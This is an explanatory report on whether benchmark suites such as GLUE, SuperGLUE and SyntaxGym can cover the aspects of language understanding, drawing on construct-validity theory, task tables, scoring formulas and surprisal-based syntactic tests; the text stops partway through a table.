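# Can Benchmark Suites Such as GLUE and SyntaxGym List the Aspects of Language Understanding?

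## What GLUE and SyntaxGym test, and what makes a test valid

GLUE and SyntaxGym are collections of tests for computer programs that process English. Researchers have used GLUE to estimate how well a program understands language in general, and SyntaxGym to find out whether it has learned particular rules of grammar. Both divide a large ability into a finite list of parts, use collected or written test items to score programs on each part, and report the results together, often as a single number. What that number can show depends on how the list relates to the whole ability, and on whether any finite list could cover it.

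In this report, an *aspect* of language understanding is any component of it, whether or not anyone has named or tested it. *Phenomenon* is a narrower term, meaning a named linguistic pattern that a test can target, such as subject-verb agreement. A *suite* is a collection of tests reported together, and an *average score* is one number that combines a program's results on all parts of a suite.

### Benchmarks and language models

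A benchmark is a task together with a metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school arithmetic word problems used to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly. Researchers infer the ability from the answers, without observing the reasoning itself.

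Most of the programs that researchers now test are language models, which assign probabilities to words in context. As Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, developers train such a model to predict the next word in a sequence, then check its predictions on text they held back from training. After the words "The farmer near the clerks", a model that has learned English agreement should give "knows" a higher probability than "know", even though the plural noun "clerks" comes right before the verb. Researchers often convert a probability *p* into surprisal, −log *p*, which is higher for less expected words. With logarithms in base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits.

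### The two suites

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) created GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) to encourage systems whose handling of language was "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset". It combines nine existing English tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A public leaderboard ranks systems by the unweighted average of their task scores. The training sets deliberately varied in size, from 634 examples to about 393,000, so that a system could do well on the small tasks only by carrying over what it had learned elsewhere. This is a large part of why a high average was supposed to indicate general ability. GLUE also includes a separate diagnostic set, tagged by linguistic phenomenon, that does not count toward the average.

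SyntaxGym has a narrower aim than GLUE, and its method is closer to experimental psychology. Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) built it as a website where linguists could submit tests and engineers could submit language models, with every model running on every test. They started it with eight models and 33 tests, each on a different grammatical phenomenon. (They call each test a "test suite"; this report calls it a "SyntaxGym test" to distinguish it from the whole collection.) A SyntaxGym test compares a model's surprisal at a critical word across nearly identical sentences and counts how often the difference goes in the direction the grammar predicts. Part of the motivation was that models with similar perplexity, the usual overall measure of word prediction, can differ a good deal in what they have learned about syntax.

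GLUE quickly became too easy for the best models. BERT, a language model from 2018, soon dominated it, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that within roughly two years the best models were scoring at or above the estimated human level. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019 with tasks that demand more reasoning, but the leading systems now meet or exceed the human baseline on it too, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

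A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models when their scores bunch together near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation. To measure it, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the estimated statistical error of that gap. If *R* is the result, their index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models lie within 1 point of one another while the estimated error is about 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92. They studied 60 benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, and found high saturation in 29. The two most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and a small number of test items.

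Researchers still use both families of tests, now mostly to study how models are built and what happens inside them. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), which studies how much text a model should take in at once during training, includes SuperGLUE as a midpoint between plain word prediction and closed-book knowledge questions. SyntaxGym appears more often in work on grammar. *GiLT* (2026) adds grammatical dependency graphs to a language model and reports a gain of 7.6 points on SyntaxGym over its baseline. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sorts SyntaxGym's sentences into acceptable and unacceptable ones for evaluation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) tests whether internal units found with another suite, BLiMP, also respond to SyntaxGym's sentences. BLiMP, also from 2020, consists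 of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and of which only one is acceptable.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports SyntaxGym results but criticizes the suite for having only about 20 to 40 items per pattern, compared with 1,000 in BLiMP. With 20 items, one changed answer moves the score by 5 percentage points.

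### What makes a test valid

When the best models score near the ceiling on a suite named for language understanding, people may conclude that those models understand language. Psychologists faced this kind of inference long before language models existed, because intelligence and anxiety, like language understanding, cannot be observed directly. They use the word *construct* for an attribute that a tester postulates and takes test performance to reflect.

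The classic paper on test validity, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), distinguishes several situations. Sometimes the tester has an outside criterion. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks wants only to predict good work, so it is enough to show that the scores correlate with good work. In other cases the tester cares about the very behaviour in the test and can define the full set of items that would count. The test then has *content validity* if its items are a proper sample of that set. But often there is no criterion or set of items that everyone accepts as defining the quality being tested. The tester then has to establish *construct validity* by arguing from indirect evidence that the scores reflect that quality, which is called the construct.

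Their worked example shows when a test needs more evidence. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The anxiety interpretation predicts the first two correlations and not the others, so all of these results support it.

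A GLUE score is likewise easy to defend as a record of performance on nine datasets, but if it is read as a measure of language understanding, other explanations are possible, including that the system has learned the quirks of the datasets. Wang and colleagues had to reissue one of the nine tasks because an artifact in the first release let systems treat it as an easier problem than intended. Bean and colleagues apply the older vocabulary to language models with small changes. They define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the construct, and content validity as the degree to which the task's content represents all the important parts of the construct. Kearns complains that AI researchers commonly skip the argument and report benchmark results as if they were the abilities themselves.

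Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gives two main ways a test can fail. It may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls *construct underrepresentation*. Or it may measure something unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls *construct-irrelevant variance*. Messick thinks that every assessment suffers from both to some extent.

A driving test illustrates the difference between construct underrepresentation and irrelevant variance. If every candidate takes the road test at noon, the examiner never sees anyone drive in the dark. A test meant to certify that someone can drive then underrepresents the construct, however carefully the examiner marks parking, junctions and lane changes. Irrelevant variance occurs when something other than driving skill affects the score. A candidate who has rehearsed the examiner's usual route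 forty times scores too high, while a good driver who barely speaks the examiner's language and misses half the instructions scores too low.

Adding topics fixes only one of these faults. A night section would repair the omission in the driving test, but a candidate who knows the route by heart would still pass easily, perhaps more easily if the night section used the same streets. Similarly, adding new phenomena to a language suite widens its coverage but doesn't stop a model from exploiting some regularity in how the test writers build their sentences.

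Messick also insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The noon test is good evidence for a licence restricted to daylight hours. GLUE and SyntaxGym can therefore be called valid or invalid only with respect to a particular conclusion. People can also disagree about what a construct includes. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of a broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. For language, the dispute is over knowledge of the world. Wang and colleagues treat it as part of understanding, since they made common sense and world knowledge one of the four main categories in their diagnostic set. Gauthier and colleagues wanted to test syntax, so they favoured sentences that differ as little as possible in anything except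 grammar, which should keep knowledge of farmers and clerks from affecting the result.

### What it would mean to list the aspects

People who doubt that a suite can "enumerate the aspects of language understanding" may be doubting any of three claims, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

The strongest claim is that the suite contains every aspect. For driving, that would mean separate tests for night, rain, ice, motorways, mountain roads and every other condition a driver might meet. If one were missing, the claim would be false. The claim also presupposes that the construct has a boundary, so that somebody could in principle tell when the suite was complete. Messick would have testers draw that boundary from a theory of the domain or from an analysis of what people do in it.

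A suite could instead be a fair sample of the aspects, as an opinion poll samples voters. This is content validity in Cronbach and Meehl's original sense, and it requires a defined universe of possible items and a systematic way of drawing from it. If a suite meets both requirements, its average score estimates performance over the whole universe, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Without a defined universe, even a large and varied suite gives no basis for that estimate.

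The weakest claim is that the suite covers enough to put models in the right order. Let F(*m*) be the score that model *m* would get if every aspect were tested and suitably weighted, and let T(*m*) be its average score on the suite. The claim is that T(*m*) is greater than T(*n*) whenever F(*m*) is greater than F(*n*), even if T is far from F. Suppose that Ana scores 90 by day and 40 by night, while Ben scores 80 by day and 85 by night. The noon test puts Ana ahead, but if day and night count equally, Ben leads by 82.5 to 65. If the better performer by day were also the better performer by night, the noon test would rank them correctly without testing them at night. Even then, the ranking would not show whether the better of the two was safe at night.

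How much a missing aspect matters depends on how closely the aspects of language understanding are related. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the idea of temperature began with things feeling hot to the touch, and how the mercury thermometer later replaced touch as the better measure. A thermometer measures only the expansion of a liquid, which is enough because physical theory ties that expansion to heat. If language understanding resembled temperature, a few well-chosen tests might be enough, and missing aspects would hardly matter. But if it is more like driving, which combines skills that a person can have separately, a model could fail unnoticed on any aspect missing from the list. Messick treats this as an empirical question, where the evidence for generalizing a score beyond the test's tasks is how strongly those tasks correlate with others from the same domain.

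Neither team claimed that its suite lists every aspect of language understanding. Wang and colleagues wrote that GLUE's tasks cover a broad range of domains and difficulties, and their leaderboard commits them to ranking models. The word "general" in GLUE's name suggests something nearer to a fair sample. Gauthier and colleagues left SyntaxGym's list open so that anyone could add a test. Missing aspects therefore don't refute either suite by themselves, and the serious doubts concern sampling and ranking. Ranking is also difficult for GLUE and SuperGLUE when the leading models all score near the ceiling, because the differences between them can be smaller than the measurement error. The suite then couldn't rank those models even if its coverage were perfect.

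## How GLUE selects its tasks and phenomena

Wang and colleagues built GLUE's nine tasks from existing datasets because the field had "implicitly agreed" that these were challenging and interesting. They did not derive the tasks from a theory of what understanding a language involves. They wanted the tasks to be varied and difficult, whereas SentEval, an earlier collection, focused heavily on sentiment analysis and included tasks that systems had nearly solved. They also kept the format simple. Every item is one sentence or a pair of sentences, and the system returns a label or, for one task, a number.

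### The nine tasks and their average

Seven of the nine tasks use pairs of sentences, and four of those test *entailment*, meaning whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise). In one example, the premise is that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is that the hypothesis does not follow, although many readers will know that it is true.

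GLUE adapts two of its entailment tasks from other kinds of task. QNLI comes from a question-answering dataset, and the system decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that require everyday knowledge. In one, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, Pete puts them in his book, and the reader has to work out that the "he" who should have been more truthful is Mark. GLUE replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn, and the system decides whether the resulting sentence follows from the original.

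The launch scores in the table are from Wang and colleagues' best baseline, a recurrent neural network trained on all the tasks together. The other two columns come from *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), for which Nangia and Bowman hired people to do the same tasks. The leading system at the time was BigBird, a version of BERT trained on several of the tasks at once. All scores are multiplied by 100, and for tasks with two metrics the table gives the mean.

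| Task | What the system decides | Metric | Launch, 2018 | BigBird, May 2019 | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | Matthews correlation | 33.6 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Accuracy | 90.4 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
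| STS-B | How similar are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 73.3 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| QQP | Do these two Quora questions ask the same thing? | Accuracy and F1 | 73.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy on genres seen and not seen in training | 74.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 79.8 | 95.8 | 91.2 |
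| RTE | Does the hypothesis follow? | Accuracy | 58.9 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence follow once a name replaces the pronoun? | Accuracy | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | | | **70.0** | **83.9** | **87.1** |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can overstate a system's ability when one answer is much more common than the other. In MRPC 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answers "yes" is right 68% of the time. For such tasks GLUE also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs the system calls paraphrases that really are) and recall (the share of real paraphrases it finds). The Matthews correlation used for CoLA runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

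To get the overall score, the GLUE website first averages the metrics within a task. On MRPC the launch system had an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4, which gives 81.2. It then takes the plain mean of the nine task scores:

(33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.25 + 73.7 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) / 9 = 630.25 / 9 ≈ 70.0

Each task counts for one ninth of the overall GLUE score, however many test items it has. WNLI has 146 and QQP about 391,000, so one WNLI answer affects the score roughly as much as 2,700 QQP answers. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept equal weights in GLUE's successor, *SuperGLUE*, explaining that they had no fair criterion for choosing others.

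### The diagnostic set

For the diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues started from a list of phenomena. They based it loosely on FraCaS, a hand-written set of inference problems from 1996, and arranged it in four groups.

| Group | Phenomena | Labelled examples | An illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 7 | 368 | "I recognize that X" entails X, but "I believe that X" does not |
| Predicate-argument structure | 12 | 424 | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke", but not "Jake broke" |
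| Logic | 12 | 364 | "All parakeets have two wings" entails "My parakeet has two wings" |
| Knowledge | 2 | 284 | The two tags are common sense and world knowledge |

For each phenomenon, GLUE starts with a real sentence from the news, Reddit, Wikipedia or an academic paper that can easily be adapted to show it. It edits the sentence to make a pair that differs as little as possible, then labels the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. There are 1,100 labelled examples in total. The counts in the table add up to more than that because one example can carry several tags.

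One pair, tagged for quantifiers and double negation, consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". With the longer sentence as the premise, the label is *neutral*, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight or may never have seen one at all. In the other direction, the shorter sentence entails the longer, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one that wasn't flying.

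The pair is useful because a system that treats deleting words as a sign of entailment gets both directions wrong. Deleting words from a sentence usually leaves something that still follows. For example, "I saw a red car" entails "I saw a car". But here the system will answer "entailment" for the first direction and miss it in the second. Wang and colleagues found that their baselines with attention (a mechanism that matches words across the two sentences) treated deletion as a sign of entailment even in contexts that reverse the inference.

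They score the set with R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels. Suppose there are *s* examples and the system gets *c* of them right. Let *p*ₖ be the number of times it answers with label *k*, and *t*ₖ the number of examples for which *k* is correct. Then

R₃ = (*s*·*c* − Σ*p*ₖ*t*ₖ) / √[(*s*² − Σ*p*ₖ²)(*s*² − Σ*t*ₖ²)]

The subtraction removes the credit a system would get by guessing. In the diagnostic set, 42% of the labels are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. If 100 examples have these proportions and a system predicts each label as often as it appears in the answer key, both sums are 42² + 35² + 23² = 3,518. With 70 right answers, the score is (7,000 − 3,518) / (10,000 − 3,518), or about 0.54. Random guessing in the same proportions gets about 35 right and scores 0.

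Six researchers in language processing labelled 100 randomly chosen examples. Their average score was 0.80, which on the same assumption means about 87 correct out of 100. The best baseline at GLUE's launch scored 0.28, or about 53 correct.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the diagnostic set's labels could be guessed from the hypotheses alone. This is possible in some entailment datasets because the people who wrote the contradictions tended to use certain words. Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on only the hypotheses from large entailment datasets, then ran them on the diagnostic set. The classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to the one in three expected by chance.

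This rules out only one kind of shortcut. A system that reads both sentences can still rely on individual words that hint at the answer. Wang and colleagues think this happened with universal quantification, where the best baseline scored 0.85 and spotting words such as "all" was often enough. A system can therefore score well on a phenomenon without understanding much about it.

The GLUE paper calls its diagnostic set an analysis tool, not a benchmark, and says that scores on it are not expected to reflect overall performance. A reader may compare two models on the same category but not one model's scores on two categories. If a model scores 0.40 on double negation and 0.20 on coreference, the double negation sentences may simply have been easier. The paper also says that the categories follow no particular linguistic theory and that others could reasonably draw them differently. For example,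 the suite CLUE makes negation and conjunction top-level categories, while GLUE puts them under logic, according to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025).

### The human estimate and SuperGLUE

The best average GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019. To find out how much room was left for improvement, Nangia and Bowman had crowdworkers practise on 20 examples of each task and then label up to 500 test items. The majority vote of five workers per item scored 87.1.

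Nangia and Bowman call this estimate conservative, with some reason. On CoLA, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3, against the crowdworkers' 66.4. On the Quora questions, people did worse than the models, and Nangia and Bowman admit they couldn't write concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels. BERT could learn the labelling habits from 364,000 training examples. When they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5.

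WNLI accounts for all of the remaining 3.2-point gap between BigBird and the crowdworkers. People scored 95.9 on that task, while no system had beaten the 65.1 that comes from always giving the most common answer. Over the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and the crowdworkers 85.9. By early July 2019, another model had reached 88.4 on the full average, above the human estimate.

The score on the diagnostic set was then 0.42, compared with a human average of 0.80. Models had improved on double negation but were still at or below chance on some other phenomena. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that GLUE's average could no longer measure progress, although its larger goals were still far from being met.

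SuperGLUE selected its tasks by a more explicit procedure than GLUE, starting with a public call that drew about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text, allow automatic scoring, come with public training data and a suitable licence, and be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. SuperGLUE then compared BERT with human workers on the remaining candidates and dropped those where BERT scored close to or above the workers. It dropped one paraphrase task because BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. Two of the eight final tasks, RTE and the Winograd puzzles, were the hardest in GLUE. The rest included questions about whole paragraphs and a test of whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, like "board" in "room and board" and in "he nailed boards across the windows".

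Choosing tasks this way is sensible for a competition meant to last, but it makes the list depend on the models available in 2019. The selection left out whatever BERT could already do, even if it might be central to understanding English. The suite therefore over-represents what was hard for one generation of models, so we can't use its average score to estimate performance on the language as a whole.

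At first, the best baseline on SuperGLUE scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. In January 2021, VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that two models had closed the gap, and quoted Bowman's view that SuperGLUE could detect little further progress. By 8 October 2022, seven entries scored above the human estimate. The leader, described in Zhong, Ding and colleagues' *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), averaged 91.3 but still trailed people on the word-sense task, 77.4 to 80.0.

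GLUE's design has stayed influential longer than its leaderboard. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes GLUE as superseded, but also as one of the few benchmarks that others tend to be modelled on. *ltzGLUE* (2026) adapts it to Luxembourgish, following versions in Korean, Russian, Bulgarian and Sinhala, and *PEFT-Bench* (2025) uses both English suites to compare efficient ways of adapting a trained model to new tasks.

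### The "everything in the whole wide world" critique

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares GLUE and the image benchmark ImageNet to a museum in a 1974 children's book. The Sesame Street character Grover visits the museum, which supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper accepts that such benchmarks are useful but rejects the claim that a score on one measures progress towards a general ability.

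These critics argue that a real test of general language understanding would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved, whereas GLUE's are "samples of convenience". Part of their evidence is wrong, since the call for proposals they attribute to GLUE was SuperGLUE's. But correcting this doesn't help GLUE, because its paper describes no comparable search and justifies the tasks by their standing in the field. The critics also complain that the tasks don't systematically cover negation or pragmatics (how people use context to convey more than their words literally mean). GLUE's diagnostic set partly answers the complaint about negation, with separate tags for plain, double and morphological negation, but none of its 33 tags is for pragmatics.

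Their next objection is that GLUE mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of English grammar is relatively self-contained and carries over from one text to another, while world knowledge is open-ended. This is a limited criticism of GLUE's design, because Raji and colleagues agree that understanding language takes both. In the Reeve example, a reader even has to set outside knowledge aside to judge what the sentence supports. The mixture does make errors hard to interpret, however. A system that picks Pete as the one who should have been more truthful may have failed to resolve the pronoun, or may lack knowledge of what people expect of liars. Someone might also hope to finish a list of English constructions, but nobody could list everything covered by the tags "common sense" and "world knowledge".

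The most sweeping argument is that no dataset could cover language understanding, because every dataset is finite and reflects a particular context. GLUE is in English, and its text comes from particular sources such as film reviews, news and Quora. Raji and colleagues say that adding more datasets would not fix this. Stated so broadly, the argument goes too far, since a finite sample can be fair if it comes from a defined universe of items. But GLUE has no such universe. In the talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman (2020), one of GLUE's creators, concedes that there is "no satisfying natural distribution" of test examples. Random text from the web or books rarely isolates understanding. Search queries reflect what users expect a search engine to handle. Experts who write examples concentrate on phenomena they already know how to describe.

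GLUE's defenders can reply that it was meant to reward knowledge shared across tasks, and some evidence suggests that it did. Wang and colleagues' best jointly trained baseline averaged 70.0, while their best set of single-task models averaged 66.5. RTE and MNLI test nearly the same judgement, but RTE has 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 393,000. BERT, trained on each task separately, scored about 16 points lower on RTE than on MNLI. BigBird, which learned the sentence-pair tasks together, scored less than 3 points lower.

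Nangia and Bowman's experiments with less data partly support the same conclusion. With at most 500 training examples per task, BERT still averaged 68.5, more than any of the original single-task baselines scored with all the data. It must have gained a good deal of usable knowledge of English from its earlier training on general text. But with the full training sets it scored 80.5, so 12 points of its average depended on having many more examples of the particular tasks. On the diagnostic set, joint training lowered the best baseline's score from 0.28 to 0.22.

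Raji and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept much of it. They say that testing whether knowledge gained on one task helps on another measures a specific and potentially well-defined kind of generality, but they rightly deny that this amounts to general language understanding. The evidence for transfer comes from nine tasks, most of which involve judging pairs of written English sentences, and it does not show how well knowledge would transfer to conversation, irony or long arguments.

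How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. Bowman describes GLUE's purpose as giving researchers outside the field a single number for trying out new techniques. For that, GLUE only has to rank methods roughly correctly on problems that specialists care about, which a convenience sample may do. The critique applies far more strongly to Microsoft's January 2021 announcement that its model DeBERTa had passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE. The company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", though it added that the model was "by no means" at a human level of understanding. Results on SuperGLUE's eight tasks could support that caveat, but not the claim about general AI.

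## How SyntaxGym scores a grammatical phenomenon

Researchers score a system on GLUE by comparing its labels or numbers with an answer key. On SyntaxGym, they only compare the surprisals that a language model gives to particular words. They don't train the model on the test or give it instructions, so it cannot lose points by misreading instructions.

### Minimal pairs and surprisal

The method grew out of pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" for "are". As with the farmer near the clerks, a model that goes by the nearest noun will pick the wrong verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used agreement to test LSTMs, a kind of recurrent neural network. They concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to teach an LSTM syntax-sensitive dependencies.

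*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) uses about 350,000 sentence pairs built from templates, some as simple as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". The pairs cover agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and *negative polarity items*, words like "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation earlier in the sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

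SyntaxGym uses surprisal, which for a word *w* after a context *C* is −log₂ p(*w* | *C*). The difference between two surprisals shows how many times more probable one word is than the other. If "are" has a surprisal of 3 bits after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" has 5, the model gives "are" 2² = 4 times the probability of "is". The surprisals of consecutive words add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence. Surprisal also predicts how much difficulty people have reading a word, so test writers can borrow designs from reading experiments.

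Perplexity comes from averaging surprisal over every word of a text:

PPL = p(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ)^(−1/*n*) = 2^(mean surprisal)

If four words have surprisals of 2, 4, 1 and 5 bits, the mean is 3 and the perplexity is 2³ = 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely words. Marvin and Linzen object that this average mixes grammar with everything else that helps to predict a word, such as common phrases and the meaning of the passage. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so the hard cases have little effect on the average. Suppose a model averages 6 bits over 1,000 words. If its surprisal at one correct verb rises from 2 bits to 6, enough to make it prefer the wrong form, its perplexity only goes from 64 to about 64.2. Marvin and Linzen cite an earlier experiment in which a model with slightly better perplexity than an LSTM made three times as many errors on difficult agreement.

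Some linguists object to minimal pairs too. People can judge a sentence without seeing its ungrammatical twin, so if probability reflected grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate the good sentences from the bad. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply with a simple theory of where the probability of a sentence *s* comes from. A speaker has a message *m* and expresses it either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0), so that

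P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*)

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. An unlikely message can therefore pull a perfectly good sentence below a faulty one. The language model GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than "The moon emerge", because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. When two sentences express the same message, P(*m*) is the same for both, and what remains is mostly the effect of the error.

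Their experiments on about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs largely fit the theory. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B chose the right member of English pairs about 80% of the time. When the same kinds of sentences were pooled without pairing, probability separated good from bad poorly, scoring at most 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. This explains why no probability threshold works, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because people can judge a single sentence and a test built from pairs doesn't measure whether a model can.

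The theory also shows how a pair can give a misleading result. In "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself", only the first is grammatical, but sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about Cordelia, so a model that prefers the second may still have learned the rule for reflexives.

### Items, conditions and rules

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes the tests that SyntaxGym started with. A test typically has 20 to 30 *items*, and each item is a group of sentences, called its *conditions*, that share most of their words. The test writer divides every sentence into *regions*, marks the region where the grammar should affect the model's surprisal, and writes inequalities between the surprisals there. The model passes an item only if every inequality holds.

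One item in the agreement test has four conditions. Two begin with "The farmer near the clerks" and two with "The farmers near the clerk", and within each two, one sentence continues with "knows" and the other with "know". The surprisal of "knows" must be lower than that of "know" after the singular subject, and the reverse must hold after the plural one. A model that always prefers "knows" gets one comparison right in every item but passes none of them. (Hu and colleagues credit such a model with 50%, which is its share of correct comparisons and not its score under their own two-part rule.)

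Measuring one region keeps the probabilities of the other words from deciding the result. Marvin and Linzen had to compare whole sentences for pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", which differ at the first word but only show the error at "ever". Their LSTM scored 40%, below chance. Word-by-word probabilities suggested that it did tell the sentences apart at "ever", but the ungrammatical sentence's higher probability elsewhere outweighed that difference.

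SyntaxGym's version compares surprisal at the polarity item alone. The word "any" should have lower surprisal after "No managers that respected the guard have had" than after "The managers that respected the guard have had". The test also includes a decoy, "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", in which "no" is inside a clause about the managers and cannot license "any". A model that relies only on the presence of an earlier negative word will fail.

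### A garden-path item, step by step

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then forces them to switch to another. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", most readers take "kicked" as the main verb and think the child did the kicking. They slow down at "found", which only fits if somebody kicked the child.

A writer can prevent the misreading by spelling out "who was kicked", or by using a participle such as "forgotten" that cannot be a past-tense main verb. The test crosses these two changes, giving four conditions. The surprisals below, all measured at "found", are invented.

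| Condition | Opening of the sentence | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reduced, ambiguous | The child kicked in the chaos found | 14 | 14 |
| B: unreduced, ambiguous | The child who was kicked in the chaos found | 9 | 9 |
| C: reduced, unambiguous | The child forgotten in the chaos found | 10 | 13 |
| D: unreduced, unambiguous | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found | 8 | 7 |

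"Reduced" means that "who was" is missing, and "ambiguous" describes the verb form. If S(A) is the surprisal in condition A, and so on, the rule has three parts:

1. S(A) > S(B): spelling out "who was" makes "found" less surprising.
2. S(A) > S(C): so does using an unambiguous participle.
3. S(A) − S(B) > S(C) − S(D): "who was" helps more when the verb is ambiguous.

Model 1 passes, since 14 > 9, 14 > 10 and 5 > 2. Model 2 meets the first two conditions, since 14 > 9 and 14 > 13, but fails the third, because 14 − 9 = 5 is less than 13 − 7 = 6. Adding "who was" lowers Model 2's surprisal more when the participle is unambiguous than when it is ambiguous. Model 2 may assign low probability to reduced relative clauses whatever the verb, in which case its high surprisal in A is no evidence that it parsed "kicked" as the main verb. The first two inequalities alone could not have shown this.

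All four sentences are grammatical, so this test measures something different from the agreement test. A model passes if it has trouble where human readers do. That is reasonable to ask of a model of English, because "kicked" after "The child" is usually the main verb, so a good predictor should expect that. But the result depends on how a reader processes a sentence word by word as much as on which sentences the grammar allows.

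### Chance and the overall score

The rules differ in strictness, so a score means little without the chance level, which Hu and colleagues define as the score of a model whose probabilities are randomly ordered. Chance is 50% for a rule with one inequality and 25% for a rule with two separate ones.

The chance pass rate for the garden-path rule is harder to work out. Four surprisals can come in 24 orders, and A is higher than both B and C in 8 of them. The third part of the rule is equivalent to A + D > B + C. In 6 of the 8 orders this follows automatically, because D is higher than at least one of B and C. In the other 2, D is the lowest, and the result depends on the sizes of the gaps between the surprisals. Chance is therefore between 25% and 33%. Hu and colleagues put it "somewhere below 25%", which is too low. For the polarity tests, the same counting gives 5/24, while they give 5/32.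 These corrections hardly matter for strong models, but a model that passes 30% of garden-path items may be doing no better than guessing.

GPT-2 does much better than that in a sample run from Gauthier and colleagues, passing 22 of 28 items (79%) in the garden-path test described above.

A model's accuracy on any SyntaxGym test is the share of the test's items that it passes. Hu and colleagues sort the tests into six groups, which they call circuits, according to what a model has to keep track of.

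| Group | Tests | Example of what the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | The verb matches "farmer", not "clerks" |
| Licensing | 10 | "Herself" and "any" appear only with a suitable earlier phrase |
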